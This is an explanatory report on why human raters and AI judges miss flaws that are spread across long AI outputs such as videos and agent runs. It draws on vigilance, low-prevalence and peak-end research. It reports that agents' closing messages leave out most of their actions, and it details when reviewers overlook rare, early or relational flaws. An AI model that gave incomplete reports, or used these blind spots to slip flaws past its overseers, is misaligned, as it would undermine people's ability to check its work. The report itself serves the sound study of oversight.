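# Human Oversight of Outputs Whose Flaws Are Spread Across Time

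## What it means for a flaw to be spread across time

Human oversight of AI outputs means that people, or other AI models acting on their behalf, check what an AI system has produced. Many of these outputs are long. A video generator turns a sentence of text into a clip of many frames, and an AI agent (a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the results until it judges a task finished) may take a hundred actions before it returns a result. A flaw in such an output can be a mismatch between two points that each look fine on their own.

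*Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models find defects in generated video, includes a clip that shows two footballs, then one, then two again. Either number of balls would look normal in a single frame. To notice the flaw, a viewer has to remember the earlier count and rule out that the missing ball rolled out of view or behind something.

In an invented case, a company asks a data-analysis agent what share of its customers renewed their contracts. At step 14, the agent drops the customer records that have missing fields. At step 110, it reports that 75 percent of all customers renewed. Dropping incomplete records is routine, and the final sentence is clear and matches the arithmetic on the remaining records. But the 75 percent figure covers only customers with complete records. If a fifth of the records were incomplete, and only 40 percent of those customers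 renewed, the figure for all customers is 68 percent. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of exclusion as an example of a choice that may be reasonable but still needs the user's judgment, because it can change which population the analysis represents.

### Four kinds of flaw

A local flaw can be seen by looking at a single frame or step. A relational flaw is a mismatch between two or more points in a sequence that each look acceptable alone. How long a local flaw lasts matters to the reviewer, as does whether a relational flaw arises in one jump or through gradual drift, a series of changes each too small to notice. These distinctions give four cases. The examples in the table are invented, except for the footballs.

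| Flaw | In a video | In an agent's run | What the reviewer must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting local flaw | A hand has six fingers from start to finish | Every chart lacks labels on its axes | Look |
| Brief local flaw | A face smears for a fifth of a second | One command out of 110 contains a password in plain text | Look at the right moment |
| Relational flaw | Two footballs become one, then two again | The agent drops records at step 14 and describes the whole population at step 110 | Hold one point in memory and compare it with another |
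| Gradual drift | A face slowly becomes another face | The agent's working definition of "customer" narrows a little each time it rewrites its script | Compare points that lie far apart |

A reviewer can see a local flaw by stopping at the right place, and spending more time makes that more likely. More time per frame does not solve the problem in the football clip, because a reviewer could study every frame with full attention and pass them all. To catch the flaw, the reviewer has to remember the number of balls from the opening second, when nobody knows that it will matter. Similarly, nothing at step 14 marks the dropped records as something to remember for a claim 96 steps later.

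Gradual drift is harder to catch than a sudden change. Comparing each frame with the one before it would reveal the vanishing football, at least if the ball vanishes while in plain view. No such comparison would reveal the change in the drifting face, which is noticeable only when someone compares the beginning of the video with the end.

Relational flaws also can't be traced to a single step. One could repair the invented analysis at step 14, by keeping the incomplete records, or at step 110, by limiting the claim to customers with complete records. This is a difficulty for any study that asks people to name the one step where a run went wrong, usually called the critical error.

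The boundaries between the four cases are not sharp. If the second football dissolves in a visible smear, the clip has a brief local flaw as well as a relational one, and a viewer may notice the smear without counting the balls. Published taxonomies don't match these cases either, since they mostly sort flaws by what has gone wrong rather than by what a reviewer has to do. *A Survey of AI-Generated Video Evaluation* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) lists six types of error. Its "consistency errors", in which objects unexpectedly change colour, shape or identity across frames, are relational flaws or drift. Some of its "physical errors" show in a single frame, such as a paddle passing through the hull of a boat, while others show only across several, such as a ball speeding up for no reason. A clip with a "dynamic error", in which almost nothing moves, can look perfect in every frame.

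### How the material reaches a reviewer

Most ratings of generated video come from a standard procedure, which Liu and colleagues describe in a survey. Researchers collect written prompts, run them through several video models, and have people score the results. Each entry in the dataset contains a video, its prompt and a human score. The groups of raters (people who score, compare or label outputs) are often small. The survey lists 3 raters for a dataset of 2,500 videos, 27 for one of 10,000 and 60 for one of 17,600.

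The scores take two main forms. In a Likert rating, a rater scores one output on a short fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A clip's mean opinion score is the average of these scores across several raters. In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two outputs or, in some designs, can call a tie. Researchers can combine many of these choices into a ranking.

These raters' scores are used to rank video models and to train other models that predict human scores. Such a predictor can supply the reward for training a video generator, so the generator may never be trained out of the kinds of flaws that raters overlook. Liu and colleagues add that the labels in large general-purpose datasets are coarse, often a single overall score. A clip with a vanishing football and a clip with a blurry background can both get 3 out of 5.

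An agent's work usually goes to someone who wants the result. The agent's trajectory is the full ordered record of its run, including its reasoning, actions, tool results and messages. A step is one unit of the trajectory, usually one action together with the reasoning before it or the result after it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had opted in to recording. The logs contain the developers' prompts, the agents' replies, about 2 million tool calls (requests to read a file, run a command and so on) and their results, and, in more than 6,600 sessions, the agent's reasoning. Each session has over a hundred tool calls on average.

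Few people read the whole trajectory. They see a trace, which here means the part or summary of the trajectory that an interface shows, though many papers also use the word for the full record. A trace can be fairly complete. The baseline interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), for example, shows the agent's text, all its screenshots and a summary of the final answer. A trace can also be just the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing messages with the logs of executed actions in 5,851 sessions from a smaller release of SWE-chat. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the closing message recovered roughly a fifth of the types of action in the log.

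The one-in-eleven figure partly reflects the counting rule. Each claim in a message could match at most one action, so "I updated the tests" counts once however many edits it covers, and the messages contained only 20,641 claims, compared with 355,942 actions. The reconstruction score has no such cap, though it measures a model's reading, not a person's. An agent may also be more likely to mention a consequential choice than a routine file read, so neither number is the probability that the message about renewals would mention step 14. It seems safe to conclude that someone who reads only the message often sees only one part of a relational flaw. A message that leaves out many actions is not in itself a warning sign, since neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction.

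Developers review an agent's work to decide whether to accept it, send it back or discard it, and they often do each of these. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote survived into the version the user saved. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a failure report in another 45.7 percent. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code, 65.0 percent of its code survived, which could mean better code or less scrutiny; the data don't show which. The pushback figures also cover only the flaws that users noticed.

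AI models called automated judges now do much of this checking by scoring outputs, comparing them or looking for faults. A judge often receives less than the full output. In tests of video judges, Tang and colleagues sampled five frames per second, and the models then compressed those frames into tokens, the units a model computes on. The sampled frames are 0.2 seconds apart, so a defect shorter than that can fall between them. To notice that the footballs disappear, a judge needs frames from before they disappear and while they are gone, and the tokens must still represent the balls after compression.

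Judges of agents face the same problem in text. Baumann and colleagues had their judge rate each session's success from 0 to 100, using the full conversation and a summary of the tool calls. If such a summary had reduced step 14 to "ran a Python script", the judge would have seen the claim about all customers but had nothing to check it against. Sun and colleagues instead gave their judges the interaction record itself, up to the point where a user had objected, with the agent's replies split into paragraphs and each tool call paired with its result. Those inputs averaged about 54,000 tokens, or around 40,000 words of ordinary English. Such an input is more likely to include both the claim and the step that contradicts it, though they may be tens of thousands of tokens apart.

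### Measuring what reviewers catch

A reviewer scores a hit by flagging an output that contains the flaw, a miss by passing one that contains it, and a false alarm by flagging one that doesn't. Hits need careful definition when the flaw is relational. A rater who gives the football clip a low score because the grass looks blurry has not caught the missing ball, though the score may be the same as if they had.

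Counting missed flaws requires knowing where the flaws are, and one way to know is to plant them. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to software projects. Each change contradicted the project's documentation and passed its existing tests, but failed a new test written to catch it. They also built a set of real sessions in which a user's later complaint marks the decision that a judge should have raised. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, but they don't count flaws that no user complained about.

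Often nobody knows which outputs are flawed, and researchers compare raters with each other instead. Suppose two raters go through the same 100 clips. Each flags 10, and 5 clips are on both lists. Then 5 clips have two flags, 10 have one and 85 have none, so the raters agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds high, but most of it follows from how seldom they flag anything. Two raters who each flagged 10 percent of the clips at random would both flag 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of several statistics that Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

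kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 90 percent agreement can produce a very different kappa. If each rater flagged 50 clips and they shared 45, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. For rare flaws, Vanbelle and colleagues also describe the proportion of positive agreement, which divides the number of shared flags by the average number of flags per rater. With 5 shared flags and an average of 10 per rater, it is 0.50, while the equivalent figure for the clips the raters passed is 0.94.

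Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand whether the log supported 99 claims from agents' closing messages, then compared the results with a language model's verdicts. The hand check found support for 36 claims and the model found support for 66. The two agreed on 55 of the 99, which gives a low kappa of about 0.19. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic as kappa, but it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and scales with more than two values. It estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled ratings, with a small correction for sample size. On the 100 clips, alpha is 0.45. All of these statistics are imprecise when there are few items. In a worked example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate, and the kappa of 0.45 has a 95 percent confidence interval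 from 0.22 to 0.67.

Researchers often report an intraclass correlation for numerical scores. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) defines the underlying idea of reliability as the variance from real differences between the items, divided by that variance plus the variance from error. The coefficient has several versions, which can give different results for the same scores. If one rater always scores one point below a colleague, the two agree perfectly under the "consistency" version, but the gap lowers the coefficient under the "absolute agreement" version.

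The coefficient also depends heavily on whether it describes one rater or the average of several. Averaging four raters whose errors are independent leaves the real differences unchanged and cuts the error variance to a quarter. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, a study in which four reviewers scored medical guidelines, the coefficient was 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of the four, almost exactly what that arithmetic predicts. The higher figure applies to a dataset built on averaged scores, but not to a company where only one person reads the agent's work.

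The arithmetic depends on raters' errors being independent, which is doubtful for relational flaws. Raters who watch the same clip at the same speed may all lose track of the same football, and averaging their ratings does not remove an error they all share. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes the general point after a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with people who had worked on annotation projects. Annotations can be reliable, meaning repeatable, without being valid, meaning correct, because annotators can agree with each other while all misreading the concept in the same way.

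If 20 of the 100 clips contain the flaw, including all 15 that at least one rater flagged, then both raters missed the other five, and the kappa calculation counts those five as agreement. Each rater has 10 hits, 10 misses and no false alarms. If both had flagged the same 10 clips, kappa would be 1, even though each would still have missed half of the flawed clips.

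## Why reviewers overlook rare flaws in long material

Psychologists first studied why people miss rare events with tasks modelled on the work of wartime radar operators, and later with X-rays and airport baggage. In most of their experiments, people look for a known target in a picture or on a moving display. A few experiments use code. Applying the findings of the others to people who rate videos or read agent trajectories is an inference.

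### Time on task

The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, asked 21 students to watch coloured dots moving along visible paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Each dot was supposed to turn aside before reaching the object. If a dot of the relevant colour kept going, the student had to press a button before it hit. Half of the relevant dots failed to turn in one condition, and 6 percent failed to turn in the other. Each condition took about 30 minutes.

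When failures were frequent, the students missed 29 percent of them in the first two minutes and about 17 percent later. When failures were rare, misses rose from 40 percent in the first two minutes to 76 percent in the last two. Tiredness alone can't explain the rise, because both conditions lasted equally long. The 76 percent is a rough figure, since each student saw only two rare failures in each two-minute block.

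The researchers also recorded brain activity. On trials that ended in a miss, they could read less from the recordings about how far the dot was from the object, which the students had to know. This let them predict misses with up to 65 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many misses therefore seem to begin with poor intake of information rather than a decision to let the dot pass.

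The decline in detection is often much smaller. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 20 percent of the items were targets. Over ten minutes of watching, detection fell from 97 to 93 percent for easy targets and from 95 to 83 percent for faint ones.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, a tendency called the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs when they can look at each image for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which non-experts searched cluttered, X-ray-like images for tools. They missed a larger share of the tools when 2 percent of the images contained one than when 50 percent did, and they raised fewer false alarms.

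Wolfe and his co-workers then tested radiologists with 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read the 100 cases as a batch, and the researchers also slipped the cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months, with the radiologists' consent. In North American screening, only three or four women in a thousand have cancer. Radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers inserted into the normal workload, more than double the rate in the batch. The images were the same, so the difference must come from the reading conditions. The rarity of cancer in the normal workload is the obvious candidate, though a test session also differs from a working day in other ways.

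In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) say that misses typically rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a larger effect from an artificial baggage task, where misses quadrupled when prevalence fell from 50 to 1 percent.

### How many rare flaws a reviewer should miss

The most common explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Signal detection theory makes this precise. Suppose that checking a clip leaves the reviewer with a certain strength of evidence, x, that the clip is flawed. For sound clips, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For flawed clips, the distribution has the same spread but a mean of d′ ("d-prime"). This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity, or how well they can tell flawed clips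 from sound ones. The reviewer flags every clip for which x exceeds a criterion, k. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are:

miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer makes the fewest errors by flagging a clip whenever it is more likely to be flawed than sound. Let p be the prevalence and φ the height of the normal curve. The rule is then to flag a clip when

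p × φ(x − d′) > (1 − p) × φ(x)

The ratio φ(x − d′) / φ(x) equals exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best criterion:

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With d′ = 2 and a prevalence of 50 percent, the logarithm is zero and k is 1. The reviewer misses Φ(−1), or 16 percent, of the flawed clips and flags 16 percent of the sound ones. At 2 percent prevalence, the odds against a flaw are 49 to 1, and k = 1 + 3.89/2 = 2.95. The reviewer can still distinguish flawed clips from sound ones equally well, since d′ is still 2, but the miss rate rises to Φ(0.95), or 83 percent, and the false-alarm rate falls below 0.2 percent.

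This seems less strange in a batch of 1,000 clips, 20 of them flawed. The ideal reviewer misses about 17 of the flawed clips and wrongly flags one or two unflawed ones, for a total of about 18 errors. A reviewer who kept the criterion at 1 would miss only 3 flawed clips but wrongly flag about 155 unflawed ones. Flagging nothing would produce 20 errors, so if both kinds of error count equally, the ideal reviewer is barely better than no reviewer.

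Misses and false alarms are seldom equally harmful. The best criterion is therefore the odds (1 − p)/p multiplied by the ratio of a false alarm's harm to a miss's harm. If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion at 2 percent prevalence is 1 again, and the reviewer should accept the 155 false alarms.

Sensitivity matters as well. The formula gives these ideal miss rates at equal costs:

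| Sensitivity (d′) | 50 percent prevalence | 10 percent prevalence | 2 percent prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 16% | 54% | 83% |
| 3 | 7% | 22% | 42% |

When flaws are rare and the evidence for them is weak, a reviewer who tries to minimise errors will flag almost nothing. Relational flaws probably belong near the top of the table, because the evidence for them depends on what the reviewer remembers of an earlier point.

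Real observers shift their criterion less than this ideal. An unbiased observer who misses 10 percent of targets at 50 percent prevalence has a d′ of about 2.56. An ideal observer with the same d′ would miss 45 percent at 5 percent prevalence and 59 percent at 2 percent. Caruso and colleagues cite miss rates of 30 to 40 percent, which are lower than either figure, and most of the experiments they analysed used a prevalence between 2 and 5 percent.

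Their meta-analysis supports the criterion account. It combines 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of low prevalence with prevalence near 50 percent. At low prevalence, observers' criteria were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported more extreme effects, which can indicate publication bias. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because of missing data.

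The shift was larger when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was the correct answer. Without feedback, the shift can reverse. In experiments on sorting ambiguous items into categories, people count more items as members of a category when real members become rare. Raters of AI outputs may never learn which flaws they missed, so laboratory results with constant feedback could overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues make the same point about applied search in general.

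### Early quitting

A stricter criterion matters only once a searcher has looked at the target. Searchers may also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. When targets are rare, they answer "absent" faster and, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, look at fewer objects in each image.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a T among similar-looking Ls, with a T in 10 percent of displays. Students who spent longer on displays without a T scored much higher on accuracy (hits minus false alarms), with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation doesn't prove that making a given person search longer would help. Researchers have tried delaying people's responses and using eye trackers to show them which parts of a display they had not yet looked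 at, but neither method removed the low-prevalence effect.

In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) designed a task that nobody could quit early. Students watched 35 disks that kept changing colour and pressed a key whenever one turned green. Disks turned green for about two seconds at a time, 60 times in one 15-minute session and 10 times in another. The students still missed a larger share of the green disks when they were rare, so early quitting can't be the whole explanation. False alarms didn't differ between the sessions, though they might have if the students' criterion for pressing the key had shifted. But no other disk came close to green, so there was little to mistake for a target.

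Reviewers of AI outputs do both kinds of search. A rater who watches a clip once at normal speed is in much the same position as Chan and Chan's students. Someone reading an agent's trajectory can stop at any step, so quitting early may matter more there.

### Mind wandering

A third explanation is that people stop thinking about a search when they rarely find anything. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else.

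People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and this effect was larger in the group with rare targets. When the researchers compared statistical models of accuracy on displays that contained a target, the best-scoring model included only mind wandering, not prevalence. They had expected mind wandering to explain part of the low-prevalence effect, but it seemed to explain nearly all of it.

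They concluded more cautiously that prevalence acts partly through mind wandering and partly in other ways. The best model had only a narrow lead, and a pure mind-wandering account would be hard to reconcile with two decades of other results. The design is another reason for caution, because each person searched at only one prevalence and the models gave each person their own baseline accuracy. Those baselines can absorb a difference between the two groups, so a model without prevalence may predict well even if prevalence matters. In the model that included both influences, prevalence had a clear effect of its own.

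Response times also suggest that mind wandering is not the only cause. People whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "absent", whereas people give this answer faster when targets are rare.

Chan and Chan's other experiments also suggest that a general lapse of attention doesn't explain the misses. In one, students searched for green bars and vertical bars in the same session, and one kind was six times as common as the other. They missed more of whichever kind was rarer, whereas a general lapse of attention should have affected both. In another experiment, students also had to report occasional flashes of the screen, and they were about equally good at this whether the search targets were rare or frequent. This second result is weaker evidence because each session had only seven flashes and lasted seven minutes, which may be too short for boredom to set in, and because a flash of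 the whole screen is easier to notice than a change in one small bar.

The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some misses. The criterion shift has the broadest support. The effect can occur without early quitting. Mind wandering plausibly contributes, but nobody has yet established how much.

Mind wandering is also the failure with the clearest link to reading. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* reports that it takes up around 20 to 40 percent of reading time. This especially affects the detection of relational flaws, because a lapse at either of the two points can make the reader miss the mismatch. Suppose a reader's mind wanders 30 percent of the time and the reader takes in nothing during a lapse. The reader then has a 70 percent chance of taking in any one step and, if lapses at two distant steps are independent, a 49 percent chance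 (0.7 × 0.7) of taking in both.

### Unnoticed changes and unexpected objects

Even an attentive viewer has to remember an earlier moment to notice that a later one conflicts with it. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change that happens during an interruption, such as a cut in a film, when no visible movement draws the eye to it.

Peltier and Becker tested the underlying memory with a much simpler task. They showed their students four, six or eight coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen for 0.9 seconds, then a single square. The students had to say whether its colour matched the square that had been in that place. If N is the number of squares, h the share of changes that a person detects and f the share of unchanged squares that the person wrongly calls changed, the number of squares held in memory is

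K = N × (h − f) / (1 − f)

Students could hold an average of 1.9 squares in memory. With six squares on the screen, an average student would remember about a third and have to guess about the others. Students who could hold more squares were also somewhat better at finding rare targets, with a correlation of 0.29.

These results show how little people may retain of a scene when they don't know which part will matter. If one of the two footballs vanished at a cut, a viewer would notice only if the number of balls was one of the few things they had stored. The results don't give a miss rate for changes across cuts, because they come from coloured squares shown for a tenth of a second, and a viewer of a video has longer to look and sees different material.

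Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Wolfe describes a test in which 24 radiologists scrolled through stacks of chest scans, looking for small, white lung nodules. One stack had a picture of a gorilla across five slices, and 20 of the 24 radiologists (83 percent) did not report it. The gorilla was large and dark, and looking for small white spots may have steered their attention away from it. Similarly, a rater checking whether a clip matches its prompt could overlook an object that nobody asked about.

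Scrolling through a stack of scans is similar to stepping through the frames of a video. Some of the radiologists watched one small region while scrolling through the whole stack, then did the same for the next region. Others looked all over each slice and went through the stack perhaps once. Wolfe's data could not show which method was better, but they weakly suggested that people more often fail to look at a target at all when it is in a stack than when it is in a single image, possibly because they overestimate how much of the stack they have covered. Following one region through all the frames has an obvious advantage for finding flaws that develop over time, though it takes many passes.

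Finding one flaw can also make people less likely to report a second in the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", although stopping the search early explains only some of the cases. A reviewer who has spotted a smeared face may therefore be more likely to miss the vanishing ball.

### Remedies and their false alarms

Any reviewer can catch more flaws by flagging more outputs, so evaluating a remedy requires counting false alarms as well as hits. In one extreme method, people pick the item in every display that most resembles the target. This eliminates the low-prevalence effect, but everyone picks something even when there is no target. The effect came back when researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

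A more practical method is a burst of trials with frequent targets and full feedback, placed before or among the ordinary trials. Peltier and Becker report that the original version raised both hits and false alarms, as a looser criterion would. The same happened when experimenters falsely told people that they had missed targets. A burst relies on its effects lasting into later trials, and *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study of skin-lesion images in which the effects of prevalence and feedback persisted beyond the block where people encountered them.

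Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared a burst with probes, which are known targets scattered through the work. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. Half the students also got a burst of 50 displays with feedback, and the other half got 50 probes with feedback. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and the researchers found no difference in how much. In a later experiment with 24 letters per display and two possible targets, probes raised the hit rate from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

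False alarms didn't rise in any of the four experiments. They were so rare, at around 1 or 2 percent, that the researchers could not calculate separate measures of sensitivity and criterion. The result is encouraging, but people in this task hardly ever mistake an L for a T. It may not hold for AI outputs, where it is often debatable whether something is a flaw.

Probes also have to resemble the real targets. When students looked for both Ts and Os but every probe contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in the later experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at items that shared features with the more frequent probe. A company that plants vanishing objects in a rater's queue might therefore improve detection of vanishing objects but not of drifting faces. Probes increase the workload too, by 20 percent in the first experiment,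 where they raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent.

A second reader helps only if the two people miss different things. If each misses 30 percent of flaws independently, both miss only 9 percent. If each also wrongly flags 5 percent of sound outputs, and a flag from either counts, false alarms rise to almost 10 percent. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, since a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect in one study but not in another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared inserted cases with a second reader and found that the inserted cases did not increase sensitivity.

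### Tests with code

Reviewing an agent's code is closer to the kind of oversight this report covers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Some of the silent defects broke a requirement in the task description, so people had to compare the code with the description to find them.

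Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This difference is consistent with participants quitting early, though part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

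Seeing the agent fail may have helped only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also improved from 28 percent in the first half of the study to 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Either feedback or practice may have caused this.

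The experiment doesn't test the low-prevalence effect, because defects were common in it. People missed most of the silent defects even though a third of the tasks had one and each task involved only a single function. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that users of computer-use agents also miss small but consequential errors in long traces. The idea that rarity itself makes reviewers miss flaws in long transcripts and in content moderation is still an inference from studies of visual search.

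Reviews of code changes that span several files provide more direct evidence on length. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites an experiment in which 106 participants were 64 percent more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of file order and later bug fixes in 182 open-source projects, also treats file order as an important and neglected factor in review quality. Reviewers may miss more bugs in later files because their attention declines or because they run out of time.

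The effect of file position also seems to depend on the kind of bug. In *First Come First Served* (2022), which tested two bugs, position affected how well reviewers found the one that showed up only in a corner case (an unusual input). The researchers suggest that the two bugs may place different loads on working memory. If so, position should matter even more for a flaw that a reviewer can find only by remembering an earlier file.

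## How viewers turn a changing experience into one score

Even when a rater notices a flaw, the only record of it may be a score given after the video ends. For *Any Time, Any Space* (2026), which presents a system for generating long videos, raters watched each video to the end and then scored it from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including whether the characters stayed consistent. The rating guide in *TempoMaster* (2025), which presents another such system, uses a single "content consistency" score for changes in a subject's appearance, repetitive motion, colour shifts and blurring.

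To give one score, the rater has to combine a minute or more of impressions. Since the 1990s, television engineers have studied how viewers do this, mostly with blocky, blurred or frozen pictures. Psychologists have studied the same process with films and physical pain.

### Late faults and worst moments

People tend to give extra weight to what they experienced last, which psychologists call the recency effect. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, showed viewers 30-second sequences with compression faults. Identical faults typically lowered viewers' ratings by about half a point more on a five-point scale when they came in the last ten seconds rather than the first ten.

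Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, found the same recency effect in 30-second clips, but it disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously as they watched. Perhaps continuous rating makes people register an early fault at the time, so they don't have to recall it later. The best predictor of the overall score was how bad the picture got at its worst, and how long a fault lasted made little difference.

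This insensitivity to length is known as duration neglect. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier experiment with short films, each of which had a second version three times as long. A weighted average of a viewer's strongest feeling and final feeling predicted the overall rating well (the "peak-end rule"), and including the film's length did not improve the prediction.

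In one experiment, 32 students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one. Just over half of the 32 correctly reported that it had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choice. A rater who ignores a flaw's length when giving a score may therefore still be able to answer a separate question about its length.

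Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on how people look back on experiences. The peak-end measure correlated at 0.58 with overall evaluations, but the plain average of the whole experience did about as well. Duration had almost no effect. In research on well-being, Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects depended on whether people were asked for a global judgment or a more specific one.

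### The Hamberg and de Ridder model

In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder (1999) fitted a formula for turning viewers' momentary ratings into overall ones, accounting for both recency and the weight of bad moments. Their viewers rated a three-minute digital television sequence continuously and gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds from the same material.

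Let m(t) be the momentary impairment, or how far the picture falls short of perfect quality t seconds into a clip of length T. Each moment gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the end:

w(t) = exp(−(T − t)/26)

A moment 26 seconds before the end therefore counts about 37 percent as much as the last one. The overall impairment, M, is a weighted average of the cubed impairments, followed by a cube root:

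M = [Σ w(t) × m(t)³ / Σ w(t)]^(1/3)

Cubing makes the worst moments dominate, because an impairment that is twice as large adds eight times as much to the sum.

Suppose a 60-second clip is perfect except for a two-second defect that lowers its quality by 60 points on a 100-point scale while it is visible. If the defect is centred on second 55, those two seconds carry about 7 percent of the total weight. The clip then loses 60 × 0.0705^(1/3), or 25 points, and scores 75. If the defect is centred on second 5, its weight decays for 50 more seconds, so it is multiplied by exp(−50/26) = 0.146. The loss is proportional to the cube root of the weight, and the cube root of 0.146 is 0.53, so the early defect has 53 percent of the late one's effect. The clip loses 13 points and scores 87.

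A plain average would give 98 in both cases. The formula also reproduces much of duration neglect, because doubling the defect's severity doubles M, while doubling its duration raises M by only about 26 percent (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26).

The 53 percent figure holds only if the rest of the clip is perfect. If the picture is 30 points below perfect throughout, the late defect raises M by 4.3 points and the early one by 0.7, or 16 percent as much. An early defect in a mediocre clip could have almost no effect on the final score.

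Some studies of shorter clips found no recency effect. In *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality* (Seshadrinathan and Bovik, 2011), 38 people watched clips of 8 to 10 seconds, and giving extra weight to the later parts made predictions of their final scores less accurate. In *Perceptual Experience of Time-Varying Video Quality*, Rehman and Wang joined five-second scenes of different quality into clips of 10 and 15 seconds, and the last scene did not dominate the overall score.

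The model is largely consistent with these results. In a ten-second clip, the first moment has 68 percent of the last one's weight, and taking the cube root raises its effect to 88 percent. A recency effect that weak would be easy to miss. In the model, moving a fault 20 seconds earlier, as Aldridge and colleagues did, reduces its effect to 77 percent. If the late faults lowered the score by two points, the early ones would lower it by about one and a half, which would match the gap they measured.

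Findings on how much weight viewers give the worst moments are harder to reconcile. For Rehman and Wang's three-scene clips, the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the average scene score and 0.62 with the worst scene's score. Cubing is less extreme than counting only the worst scene, but the result suggests that a power of 3 may not suit every kind of clip. Hamberg and de Ridder fitted both of their constants to one three-minute sequence, so neither is necessarily a fixed property of viewers.

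### Rating with a slider

The continuous ratings in these studies come from single stimulus continuous quality evaluation (SSCQE), in which viewers watch one video and move a slider along a quality scale as the picture changes. Researchers still use such ratings, as in *Satellite Streaming Video QoE Prediction* (2024), where viewers adjusted a rating bar during each video and gave an overall score afterwards.

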